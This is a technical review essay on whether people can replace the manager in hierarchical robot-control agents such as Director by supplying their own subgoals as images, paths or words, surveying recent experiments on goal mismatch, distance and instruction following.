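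A monitor's speed also matters. *Progress Probes P²* describes small networks that read a robot policy's internal activations, which keeps the computation light. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a slower monitor that uses a large vision-language model to assess video of the robot. The robot doesn't wait for the model's output. If that output took two seconds, the ant's manager would issue about 12 more subgoals in the meantime, so such a monitor could catch a lasting problem but couldn't veto individual subgoals.

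*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delay by predicting the consequences of a robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. A monitor for Director could use the world model this way, as the planning agent in *DHP* does to test whether a subgoal is within reach. But the 16-step trajectories that Director uses in training cover only 0.32 seconds of the ant's movement. The monitor would have to predict much further ahead to foresee a collision at the end of a corridor, and prediction errors could build up.

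Longer-lasting subgoals would make human review easier. The last column of this table gives the length of an imagined trajectory with two manager decisions, as in Director's training:

| Steps per subgoal | Duration | Subgoals per episode | Steps for two decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 seconds | 375 | 16 |
| 50 | 1 second | 60 | 100 |
| 250 | 5 seconds | 12 | 500 |

A person could plausibly review 12 subgoals a minute, and a single substitution would last long enough to move the ant a meaningful distance. But a bad subgoal would also last five seconds if nobody caught it, and the manager would be slower to correct the worker's mistakes. Training would also be harder, because the world model would have to predict 500 steps to cover two decisions.

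Hafner and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed duration with a rule that changes the subgoal when the worker reaches it or when a separate classifier signals a change. A viewer might then see one picture for each stage of the route, closer to the pace at which some robots already update their goals. The rule would also need a time limit, because if a person wrote an unreachable subgoal, the ant could keep walking into a wall until the episode ended.

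## Tests on goals the worker did not choose

Overriding the manager only helps if the worker can carry out the goal a person gives it. Hafner and colleagues report no trial in which a person wrote the worker's goal. The README for their code mentions no source of the worker's subgoals other than the manager, though the code may contain options that the README leaves out.

The closest evidence comes from other agents. Researchers gave some of these agents goal images from a test set. In other experiments, they kept the low-level controller the same and changed only the source of its goals. These experiments show how controllers handle goals from an outside source, but they reveal little about how well people write goals, because most of the new goals came from recordings or generative models.

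### From a photograph to a subgoal

Suppose a person wants to send Director's ant to the brown wall and has a photograph of the wall. Hafner and colleagues don't describe a way to turn the photograph into a subgoal, but their networks allow one:

1. Take the photograph from the ant's point of view, shrink it to 64 by 64 pixels and add readings of the ant's body. Together these form an observation x*.
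2. Run the observation through the representation model, repr(s* | s_prev, a_prev, x*), with some choice of previous latent state and action.
3. Either use the result directly, so that g = s*, or pass it through the goal autoencoder by sampling z from enc(z | s*) and setting g = dec(z).
4. Look at rec(g) to check that the image decoder still draws the brown wall.
5. Write g into the goal channel and keep it there for eight steps or longer.

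If the observation were a photograph from above the maze, or included body readings that don't fit the view, the world model would get an input it never received in training.

The previous latent state is harder to supply, because the ant hasn't been to the wall on this run. If the person uses the blank memory from the start of an episode, the result represents an ant that started the episode at the brown wall. If they use the ant's current latent state, it represents an ant that crossed the maze in one step. Repeating the photograph several times with no action would suggest an ant standing still. The safest choice is probably a short recording of the ant walking to the wall, but then the subgoal also includes the ant's speed and stance on that visit.

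Passing the result through the autoencoder gives the worker the kind of vector it trained on. It also compresses the person's goal into 24 bits, so an unusual scene may come out looking like a more familiar one. The person can measure part of this loss as ‖dec(z) − s*‖², which is also the manager's novelty bonus. A large value would be a sign that the goal is unfamiliar or that the autoencoder has changed it.

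Even if Director's autoencoder has a small loss, its code may omit information the worker needs. In an experiment in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), low-level policies received nearby subgoals from an optimal route. One policy used a goal encoding that came from a value function and closely tracked the number of steps to each goal, but it succeeded much less often than a policy whose encoding kept the information needed to choose actions. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the latent state, so it could preserve a wall's texture but lose a detail that determines which way to turn.

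The person also has to decide how long to hold the subgoal. The worker trained on each subgoal for eight steps, and crossing the maze takes far longer, so the ant depends on what its worker learned from the critic's estimates. If the subgoal includes forward speed, the ant can match it only while moving past the wall. If the person keeps holding that subgoal, the ant might overshoot, turn round and run past again.

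### Four kinds of mismatch

Even with a perfect conversion, a person's goal can differ from the training goals in several ways:

- **Unfamiliar content:** the goal shows something the agent has never encountered, such as a room that was closed during training.
- **Greater distance:** the ant knows both the brown wall and its present corner, but has never practised going from one to the other.
- **Impossible combination:** the parts are familiar but can't occur together, as when the camera view comes from an upright ant and the body readings from one lying on its back.
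- **Unnatural image:** the scene is possible, but the picture has blur, odd lighting or traces of the software that generated it.

A goal can have more than one of these problems. For example, a generated picture of a distant room might be blurred and show a door in the wrong place.

The distance problem arises because a worker learns from pairs of a state and a goal. If p is the distribution of training pairs and ℓ measures how badly the worker does on one of them, training reduces

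L = E_{(s,g)∼p}[ℓ(s, g)]

Pairs that never occur under p add nothing to L. Two workers that behave identically on every training pair therefore have the same loss, even if one walks to the brown wall from an unpractised corner and the other walks in circles there.

*Topological Necessities* (Shi and Li, 2026) states a theorem about a low-level policy that learns from recordings, with each training goal taken from later in the same recording as the current state. The theorem assumes that the policy has learned to act consistently well on these pairs of state and goal, and it places no bound on the error for other pairs. Good performance in training therefore can't rule out failure on other pairs, although neural networks often generalise to them.

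Shi and Li's experiments suggest that the risk exists but is manageable. Their method searches recordings for narrow places that every successful route must pass through. When they gave these landmarks directly to the low-level policy, success fell by 3.7 percentage points, even after they retrained the policy for such targets. In two probes with distant landmarks, success fell by 12.7 and 3.3 points.

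The landmarks worked much better with nearer waypoints in between. Shi and Li found landmarks in recordings of a simple point moving through a maze, then used them to guide a simulated humanoid in the same maze. The humanoid reached its goal in 96.1% of attempts, compared with 85.3% for a method that had a map but no landmarks. A worker can evidently follow targets from an outside source if software keeps the next one within the worker's trained range. But the targets also have to suit the current maze. When a change to the maze made recorded routes invalid, success with the old landmarks fell to 7.3%. Finding new landmarks in the recordings that were still valid raised it to 92.0%.

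### LEXA and its forty goal images

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) came out the year before Director. It introduced LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent built to follow goals that users specify as images. Hafner helped design LEXA, and its world model is similar to Director's.

LEXA trains without task rewards or a manager. A policy called the explorer looks for situations that the world model can't yet predict. Several networks each predict the next latent state, and the explorer earns more reward the more they disagree:

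r = (1/N) Σ_n Var_k[f_k(s)]_n

Here f_k(s) is the prediction of network k, Var_k is the variance across the networks, and N is the number of components in the prediction.

A second policy, the achiever, acts as the worker and trains on images drawn at random from everything the agent has seen. An encoder turns each image x_g into the achiever's goal, a vector e_g = enc(x_g). That vector depends on a single image, so a user doesn't have to invent a history for it as they would with Director. The achiever trains mostly in imagined trajectories, but it also attempts goals in the real environment, in equal proportion with exploration.

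After training LEXA, Mendonca and colleagues gave it 40 test images as goals, with no further learning. Twenty-four showed poses for a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot, such as lying down or balancing. The others showed blocks that a robot arm had to move between bins, or a kitchen with objects such as a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet in particular positions.

The researchers tried two rewards for the achiever. One is the cosine similarity between the current latent state and the goal's latent state. The other uses a network that predicts how many steps separate two images, and gives more reward when fewer steps remain. These are the success rates, with the best of four earlier methods for comparison:

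| Environment | Cosine reward | Step-count reward | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker poses | 73.1% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Four-legged robot poses | 56.1% | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| Blocks and bins | 45.8% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| Kitchen | 6.0% | 37.5% | 0.2% |

LEXA shows that an agent can practise on goals it finds for itself and then pursue goal images that someone else picked. But even with the better reward for each environment, the agent failed in 27% to 62.5% of attempts.

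The cosine reward worked best for poses but badly in the kitchen. Mendonca and colleagues explain that a robot can match its own position in the goal image more easily than it can move the objects, so this reward leads the robot to neglect the objects. Director's max-cosine reward also compares whole latent states and may have a similar bias. If so, a person could more easily tell the ant where to stand than tell a robot arm where to put a cup.

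The agent had not been given the test images as goals before, but it had already encountered many of the scenes while exploring. Mendonca and colleagues recorded when exploration happened to complete a test task. On the harder tasks, this happened much more often with LEXA's explorer than with an earlier method. Without a separate explorer, the agent didn't discover the more interesting block tasks at all. The images also came from the simulators in which LEXA had trained, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle real photographs or impossible scenes.

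LEXA's achiever trains on images from the whole replay buffer, which cover a wider range than the goals Director's manager currently prefers. Director's worker would therefore probably succeed less often than LEXA's achiever on a similar range of goals.

### Distance alone can defeat a worker

Push-T is a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses it to compare a new planning method with policies trained on recorded data. Each start and goal came from a recording held back from training, so every goal could be reached. Only the number of steps between start and goal changed.

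| Steps from start to goal | GCIQL, single-level | HIQL, two-level |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 55% |
| 50 | 25% | 30% |
| 75 | 7.5% | 20% |

The same disc and block appear at every distance, so unfamiliar objects can't explain the fall in success. GCIQL's result is closer to what happens when a person writes a distant goal straight into the worker's channel, because HIQL's own manager breaks the goal into subgoals for its worker. HIQL did better than GCIQL at every distance, but still failed four times out of five on the longest trips.

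A maze test in the same work separates the effect of distance from that of unfamiliar surroundings. The agents trained on 25 layouts and were tested on 20 others. When the goal was 5 to 8 squares away, GCIQL reached it in 85% of attempts and HIQL in 88%. At 13 to 16 squares, the rates fell to 33% and 48%. The agents performed fairly well in new mazes on short trips, though the layouts were new only in a limited sense because they came from the same random generator.

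A simple model shows why long trips are difficult even for an agent with an unbiased sense of distance. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a proof for an agent on a line with a goal T steps to its right. The agent estimates how far the goal is from the square on each side of it, then steps to the square that seems nearer. If the typical error in each estimate is a fixed fraction σ of the true distance, the probability of stepping the wrong way is

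Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With errors of about 10% (σ = 0.1), the agent steps the wrong way 0.3% of the time when the goal is 5 steps away, 29% at 25 steps and 43% at 75 steps. Choosing at random would give 50%. From far away, the two neighbouring squares are almost equally distant from the goal, and the errors swamp the difference.

The proof also covers an agent that first picks a subgoal k steps away and then moves towards it. For a goal 64 steps away and subgoals 8 steps away, the chance of a wrong step falls from 41% to less than 8%. A person who bypasses the manager and gives the worker a distant goal loses this advantage.

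*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports an experiment with nearer goals. In place of a trained worker, it uses a low-level controller that searches for actions whose predicted result looks like the goal, using a world model that predicts five steps ahead. Given only an image of the finished task, the controller succeeded in 30% of episodes. When the researchers replaced that image with frames from an expert's run of the same episode, each five steps ahead, success rose to 76%. The change fixed 146 failed episodes and caused no new failures.

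Success depended on the trained predictor as well as the nearby frames. In an earlier comparison with similar subgoals, the researchers replaced the trained predictor with an untrained one, and success fell to 0.8%. A competent controller may therefore fail only because its goal is too far away, but nearer goals alone won't make a controller succeed if it can't predict the effects of its actions.

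The obvious remedy for a person overriding Director is to send a series of nearby subgoals, but the person would need to know the route. The experts in these tests had already completed the task from the same starting point, which a person intervening in a new situation wouldn't have done.

### The same controller with goals from another source

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) compared several sources of goals for one robot controller. Earlier systems had used generated images as goals. In SuSIE (2023), for example, an image-editing model produced a future frame from a written instruction, and a goal-conditioned policy followed that frame directly. Liu and colleagues point out that such systems don't check whether an action will bring the scene closer to the generated image.

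Their system, PILOT, adds this check. A video model turns the current camera image and an instruction into a sequence of subgoal images. A separate policy suggests actions, and a planner refines them by predicting, only a few steps ahead, which will bring the robot closest to the next subgoal image.

Liu and colleagues tested PILOT on a real robot arm with four tasks, such as putting a cup into a bowl, and ran 20 trials of each. They also gave the planner a photograph of the completed task, a goal a person could easily supply. With the photograph as its only goal and no suggested actions, the robot failed in all 80 trials. With generated subgoals instead of the photograph, it succeeded in 55% of trials. Adding the suggested actions raised this to 68.8%.

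The photographs were accurate and showed possible scenes, so image quality doesn't explain the failures. To put a cup into a bowl, the gripper first has to move away from its final position and pick up the cup. A planner that looks a few steps ahead and compares the scene with a picture of the finished task scores this as moving away from the goal. Someone overriding a manager would face the same problem if they showed the worker only the desired result.

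Checking the generated images isn't enough either, because the robot may be unable to carry out a plan that looks right. Liu and colleagues inspected the generated videos for these tasks and found that all of them showed the robot succeeding, yet nearly a third of PILOT's real trials failed.

In simulation, the researchers replaced the generated frames with frames from a recorded expert run that began in the same state. The controller, its suggested actions and the number of subgoals stayed the same:

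| Task | Trials | Generated subgoals | Expert subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, short | 30 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Push-T, medium | 30 | 63.3% | 93.3% |
| Push-T, long | 30 | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 50 | 60.0% | 88.0% |

LIBERO-10 is a set of ten two-stage tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl into a drawer and closing it. The gain on LIBERO-10 was 14 extra successes in 50 trials, which is unlikely to be luck. The gain on short Push-T tasks was only three extra successes in 30 trials.

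Better goals clearly helped, but the swap changed several things at once. Liu and colleagues list unreachable subgoals, poor timing, low image quality and videos that don't complete the task as possible causes of the gap, and the comparison doesn't show which of these to avoid first. The test also used a planner that searches for new actions for each goal. Director's worker relies on behavior learned in training, so it might gain less from a good goal outside its usual range.

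Overrides face a further complication in PILOT because the policy that suggests actions receives the written instruction but not the subgoal image. If a person replaced the image with one that conflicted with the instruction, the planner would begin its search among actions suited to the old task. It could move away from them only as far as its search allows.

*Mind the Gap* reports a similar swap in Push-T, with goals 50 steps away, in which the latent states of real future frames replaced the higher level's predicted subgoals. The low-level planner reached the real states more reliably. Many of the predicted ones were diffuse and didn't correspond to configurations it could reach. The paper attributes this partly to the higher level's search, which can find a plan that appears to end in the right place but passes through useless intermediate states. In such an agent, a well-informed person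 might supply better subgoals than the manager does.

### Training the worker for its new source

The low-level controllers in these swaps could search for actions that suited each new goal, but a trained policy may first have to learn what the new goals mean. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Beyond Flat Policies* when they added a planner to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The network had learned from descriptions of whole tasks, such as "put the alphabet soup in the basket". The planner instead gave it short subgoals, such as "approach the soup" and "lift the soup".

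The network couldn't carry out these subgoals effectively, although they described parts of familiar tasks in plain English. Kong and colleagues cut their recordings into segments, labelled each segment with its subgoal and trained the network on them. Learning curves for two groups of tasks show a much lower initial success rate without this training. Practice by trial and error improved the network that skipped it, but its final performance was still unsatisfactory.

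After the extra training, the complete system averaged 93.5% across four groups of tasks. But on the group that tests recognition of different objects, the score was 96% with the planner and 92.6% without it, so the network could evidently do most of those tasks from the overall instruction.

Kong and colleagues then kept the planner fixed while the low-level network continued to learn. They reasoned that updating the planner would keep changing its subgoals and undo the match between the two levels. A person could cause the same mismatch by describing goals differently from one day to the next. Training a worker on many people's phrasings or pictures might help it handle such variation, but these experiments don't test that.

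*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* describes a way to train both levels on successful attempts. Images from these attempts become new subgoals for training the higher level, and the actions become new examples for training the lower one. The higher level therefore learns to set subgoals that the lower level has actually reached. If a person replaces the higher level, software can retrain only the worker, and the person has to learn the worker's limits from experience.

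Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to prevent the mismatch during training. Their system predicts a latent subgoal, and an action generator proposes movements towards it. They trained the action generator on predicted subgoals instead of the true future states in the recordings, because it receives predicted subgoals when the robot is running. They didn't compare the two kinds of training, so their results don't show how much this choice helped.

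Their results do show how much a low-level policy can benefit from a check on its actions. In one condition, the robot simply carried out the action generator's preferred movements. In the full system, a world model predicted the outcomes of many proposals and refined those that came closest to the subgoal. These are the success rates in Push-T:

| Steps from start to goal | Preferred actions only | With world-model search |
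|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 28.7% | 72.7% |
| 150 | 16.0% | 64.7% |

The version without the search is more like Director's worker, which chooses actions without testing alternatives at run time. That version did poorly in Push-T, even on subgoals of the kind it had trained on. But how much the search helps depends on the task and the world model. With a different world model and a task of moving a cube, the preferred actions alone succeeded in 94% of trials at 150 steps, slightly more often than with the search.

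Cheng and colleagues also ran a test in which two parts of the system used different goals. The action generator still proposed movements towards the subgoal, but the search scored them by their similarity to the final goal. At 150 steps in Push-T, the success rate fell from 64.7% to 6.7%. Overriding an agent like this would require changing every input that carries the goal. The action generator in SAGE also receives the final goal, so replacing only the subgoal would give it contradictory information.

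### Replacing a goal with a remembered state

Another approach leaves the low-level controller alone and moves the goal closer to its experience. Zhao, Payani and Ding (2026), in *GEMS*, store the latent state of every frame in the training recordings. When their system generates a subgoal g, it looks up the nearest stored state m and uses

- m, if ‖g − m‖ ≤ λ
- g, otherwise

The threshold λ sets how far the system may move the goal. Zhao and colleagues choose it separately for each task, using recordings they hold back from training.

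In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the lookup corrected most of the generated subgoals that skipped the grasp. The researchers trained a probe to read the cube's position from a latent state, then examined moments when the cube should still have been on the table. The probe placed the cube in the air in 15.5% of generated subgoals before the lookup and 3.2% after it. It also wrongly placed the cube in the air in 1.3% of real frames, so some of the remaining 3.2% was probably probe error.

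The lookup raised success on the cube task from 87.7% to 92.8% and helped most when the robot first had to pick up the cube. In Push-T, the system scored 70.4% without the lookup and 68.4% with it, so real frames aren't always better targets.

The method needs a memory that contains a suitable frame. Two cubes can be arranged in many more ways than one, so the nearest stored frame could be badly wrong. In three examples that Zhao and colleagues show, the stored frame misplaced a cube by 26 to 32 centimetres, while the generated subgoal was within 3 centimetres. Even with subgoals from an expert's own run, the worker succeeded on the two-cube task only 35.6% of the time, so better goals wouldn't have fixed most of the failures.

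Director could use its replay buffer in the same way. If a person's subgoal for the brown wall combined a view and a posture that could not occur together, the software could replace it with a stored state in which the ant stood at that wall. But if the ant had never visited the brown wall, the closest stored state might show the purple one. The worker would then carry out the substitute perfectly but go to the wrong wall. A strict similarity threshold and a picture of the replacement would give the person a chance to notice the error.

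A person could also choose a goal by its predicted effect. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, did this to help a version of LEXA explore. They note that a poorly trained agent sent to an unseen part of a maze may go to a familiar part instead. Their method therefore imagines how the current policy will respond to each possible goal, and picks the one that leads to the most promising place for exploration:

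max_g E[V(s_T)]

Here s_T is the state the policy reaches after pursuing g for T steps, and V estimates how much the agent could discover from there. For an override, V could instead measure how close the ant ends up to the place the person wants.

The best command under this rule does not have to show the desired place. Hu and colleagues' method sometimes selects unseen or physically impossible goals because the policy's response to them is useful. In Director, the vector most likely to bring the ant to the brown wall might decode into a picture of something else. The override could work, but the decoded goals would mislead anyone watching them about where the ant was going.

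## Trials with a person in the manager's place

Since 2025, several teams have also run trials in which people give a robot its subgoals as photographs, paths drawn on a camera image or words, rather than as latent vectors. Most of the robots are arms that move household objects, and their workers are far larger networks than Director's.

### A photograph for each stage

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot controller that takes its goals as images. An encoder turns each image into a grid of features, and a world model predicts how the features will change as the arm moves. The controller searches for the movements that minimise

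‖ẑ − z_g‖₁

where ẑ stands for the features it predicts after those movements, z_g for the features of the goal image, and the bars for the sum of the absolute differences. It carries out the first movement, takes a new camera image and searches again. The world model learned from about 62 hours of robot-arm video, none of it from the two labs where the tests took place.

The researchers gave the controller three images to have the arm pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The images showed the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The controller pursued them in that order for 4, 10 and 4 steps. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, with 20 trials for each. Octo, a policy that outputs movements directly instead of searching for them, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Director's worker also acts without a search, so Octo's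 results may be the better guide to how it would respond to a person's pictures.

The percentages are rough. When V-JEPA 2-AC only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. It did better at picking up and placing the box, which includes grasping it, so the tasks must have differed in some other way, or luck played a large part. The controller took 16 seconds to plan each action, or about five minutes for the 18 steps. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

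Someone also has to produce the goal photographs. In *RoboJEPA*, a paper on a later system, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) recorded each goal image by running the arm through a preset motion and placing the object by hand. A person who wants to redirect a robot mid-task usually can't set up the desired result first to photograph it.

Their system needed only a single image of the finished task. Its largest version grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. Some controllers can therefore evidently work out part of the route themselves, although PILOT's planner had failed in all 80 of its trials with only a photograph of the result. The pick-and-place rate is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's, but the two set-ups differed in too many ways to tell from the gap how much the extra images contribute.

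A weak controller often fails even with good subgoal images. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports tests on 108 robot-arm cases with up to two stage images each. A controller based on V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of them and never placed an object successfully. Replacing its predictor raised the overall success rate to 58.3%. The paper's own controller, which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1% overall and 76.7% on placing.

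### Drawing the gripper's path

*MolmoAct* (2025) describes a robot model that predicts a path for its gripper across the camera image before moving. A user can steer the robot by drawing a line to replace that path.

The researchers put a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of the robot and gave it an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the bowl". The model predicted a path towards one of them, and the user steered the robot towards the bowl they wanted. The researchers ran 15 trials per model and scored them by how far the task had progressed, rather than by whether it was completed. Steering with a drawn path scored 75%, 33 points more than steering with words.

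Of these trials, this one comes closest to correcting a plan the robot has already formed. But the instruction fitted both bowls, so the user's choice didn't contradict it. The model had also trained on 100 demonstrations of this task, with labels for both bowls. The trial shows that a drawn line can settle an ambiguous instruction, but it didn't test whether a line to the dirty bowl would override an instruction that said "clean".

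Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that MolmoAct accepts a drawn path only together with a text command. If the model misinterprets an object's name, the text can lead it towards the wrong object even when the path is right.

### Nearly two million commands

A person can write an instruction faster than stage a photograph, but a worker may follow only the kinds of instructions it was trained on. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on their three tasks using written instructions. It completed 53% of pick-and-place trials but none of the lifting trials, although lifting is the simpler task. The researchers suspect that verbs such as "lift" were too rare in its training data.

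Chen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a worker on many more kinds of command. They started with recordings of a small robot arm, whose 38,000 labels describe whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot". They used other AI models to find the objects and the gripper in each recording, split the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and describe each subtask in several styles:

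- **Subtask:** "reach for the carrot".
- **Motion:** "move left" or "open gripper".
- **Path:** a list of pixel positions for the gripper to follow.
- **Point:** an instruction to grasp whatever is at a given pixel position.
- **Combination:** a mixture, such as a direction of movement and the position of the carrot.

This produced nearly 2 million commands. At each moment in training, the worker received one command at random from those that described what the arm was doing, so it learned to connect the same movement with many descriptions.

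A person then took the manager's place. They watched the arm, interrupted it to type a new command and, if the command needed a position, clicked on the camera image. They had to wait at least two seconds between commands, which matched the pace of automatic managers and kept the person from driving the arm directly.

The person completed nearly 100% of the tasks when free to choose any style. These included tasks with objects whose names didn't appear in the training data, objects in unusually high places, and instructions about left and right. Success was lower with any single style, but still higher than with whole-task instructions alone. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the worker didn't need to know the objects' names. Motion commands worked best for instructions about left and right, and were the best single style overall.

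Near-perfect success is possible even if the worker fails to carry out many commands, because the person can watch a command fail and try another. If each command works 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of four attempts will work in 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, of cases. That rate is good enough for putting a carrot in a pot, because the carrot will still be there six seconds later. It would be much less reassuring if the first command had to keep the arm from knocking over a glass.

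Chen and colleagues describe the trial as an upper bound on what a manager with human-level understanding could achieve with this worker. Their automatic managers did less well. On a different set of multi-step tasks, an off-the-shelf AI model made 84% of the possible progress on average when it could choose among most of the command styles, and 64% when it could give only subtasks.

One failed run shows why the choice of command style matters. The manager, which could only give subtask commands, instructed the arm to grasp a screw, but the arm picked up a corn cob. The manager identified the mistake, instructed the arm to release the corn and repeated "grasp the screw". The arm picked up the corn again, and later a mushroom. A person restricted to the same commands might have done no better, because identifying the mistake didn't provide a way to correct it. Chen and colleagues think a motion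 command such as "move up and left" would probably have worked.

### What the arm does when told to move left

When a person types a motion command, the worker often adds movements that the command didn't specify. If its gripper is empty and the command is "move left", the arm typically moves left and down, towards an object it could pick up. If it is already holding something, it may move left and up, towards a container. If it is near a container and the command is to open the gripper, it may first move above the container and then let go.

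Chen and colleagues explain this by the recordings. When an arm with an empty gripper moved left in the training data, it was usually on its way to pick something up. The worker therefore behaves as if it were guessing which task the command belongs to. Roughly,

P(a | o, c) ≈ Σ_T P(T | o, c) P(a | o, T)

Here a is an action, o is the camera image, c is the command and T is a task that would make sense in the scene. If a carrot is the only object on the left and the command is "move left", P(T | o, c) is high for "pick up the carrot", so the arm moves much as it would if told to pick up the carrot. If a carrot and a cube are both on the right, "move right" could send the arm to either one.

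This habit probably helped the person in the trial, who could change the command only every two seconds, because the worker filled in useful details that "move left" doesn't specify. It would hinder someone who wanted the arm to move left without touching anything.

Something similar happened with the automatic managers. Sometimes the manager set the correct next step, but the arm went back and picked up the object it had just put down. Chen and colleagues suggest directing the arm to move away without grasping, although the managers rarely learned to do this.

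Chen and colleagues' worker learned by imitating recordings of useful tasks, unlike Director's worker, which trained under reward hiding. Its habits therefore reflect the purposes for which people usually moved the arm, and it keeps those habits when a person takes over the manager's role.

### Pictures drawn from a person's words

π0.7, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, can take its subgoals as both words and pictures. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it with prompts that could include the overall task, the next step, images of the near future, and labels for the speed and quality of the work. When the robot is running, either a person or an automatic manager supplies the next step in words. A separate image model then draws what the robot's cameras should show after that step. In these trials, people wrote or spoke the commands, and the image model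 produced the pictures.

Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in only 25% of the training examples. The worker can learn to predict actions much faster with a picture of the near future, because it only has to infer which movement connects the present scene to the pictured one. They removed the written step from 30% of the examples with images, so the worker had to rely on the picture. They also removed other parts of the prompt at random, which taught the worker to act with whatever combination it received.

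Some of the training images were real frames from later in the same recording. A quarter of these came from the end of the current step, and the rest from a random moment up to four seconds ahead. Ai and colleagues also included many images from the image model, because these differ from real camera frames and the worker would have to follow them during use. This deals with one of the mismatches that a substitute goal can cause, but only for images from that model. A person's sketch or a photograph taken from another angle would still be unfamiliar to the worker.

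The robot gets new subgoal images whenever the written step changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Each set takes about 1.25 seconds to generate, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Four seconds is 25 times as long as one of Director's subgoals lasts in the ant maze, so a person has some chance of noticing a bad image before the next one replaces it.

### Reversing a familiar task

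A worker trained on only one task in a given scene may repeat that task regardless of the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested this by reversing two tasks. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, a person asked for the dishes to go in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The second task was to move a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge, when the training data only showed the reverse.

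π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, on both tasks. For the microwave task, the generated images were critical. The image model had learned from a large number of pictures and videos from outside robotics, so it could draw the plate in the fridge even though the robot recordings never showed that sequence. The worker could then follow the picture. Here the picture did more than illustrate the command, because the words alone had too little influence on the arm.

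The two scores measure obedience differently. In the table-clearing task, the robot earned a point for each of 12 objects it put in the "wrong" container, so every point required it to go against its training data. The microwave task was worth six points, four of them for opening and closing the two doors. The original task also involves both doors, so a robot could in principle earn most of the points without moving the plate in the new direction.

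These tests are some of the best evidence that a person's command can override a worker's habits. But the worker learned those habits from the recordings, and no manager was sending competing subgoals. The worker also depends on an image model to turn the person's words into images. If the model generated the wrong image for an unusual command, the worker could follow it accurately and still do the wrong thing.

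### Coaching a robot through an unfamiliar appliance

Ai and colleagues also gave π0.7 kitchen tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data, such as loading an air fryer and toasting a bagel. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when the robot was given only the instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

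Coaching worked much less well with the earlier models, which generally couldn't follow the steps. Generated images improved π0.7's results further. The person still had to know how to use the appliance and divide the task into steps the robot could carry out, as a manager normally does.

Ai and colleagues used the coaching sessions to train an automatic manager to give the steps in the person's place. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this manager as with live coaching. The team didn't have to record anyone controlling the arm for these tasks.

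Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks in its training data, and in 60% to 80% of attempts at unseen tasks or familiar tasks on a new kind of robot. One of these tasks was folding a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, and ten expert operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% when they controlled the arms directly. At least for this task, a person would have gained no clear advantage by taking over the arms instead of leaving the movements to the worker.

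It is hard to know how new the "unseen" tasks were. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another robot. These examples look quite different from the test, so the robot wasn't simply replaying a recording. But 60% to 80% may be too optimistic for a goal that shares less with the training data.

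### When the scene overrides the command

Other tests show how easily a worker can ignore its goal channel. In a vision-language-action model, the written instruction serves as the goal. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models by giving them new instructions in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Each new task was possible, but it might require the robot to pick up an object that had only been part of the background during training.

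This is much like the swap test that nobody appears to have run on Director. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from the original tasks:

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task instead | Did the original task without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |

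With the original instructions, all three models succeeded in more than 94% of attempts. These high scores did not necessarily mean that a model followed instructions, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 could often identify the task from the scene alone. When several tasks shared one scene and only the instructions distinguished them, success without an instruction fell to about 10% or less.

When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required and repeated some of the new instructions, average success rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests that some of the earlier failures were due to the familiar object drawing the robots away from the new task rather than to clumsiness.

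Fang and colleagues then strengthened the instruction without retraining the main model. Their method compares the movement the robot would make with the instruction, a₁, with the movement it would make without one, a₀. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

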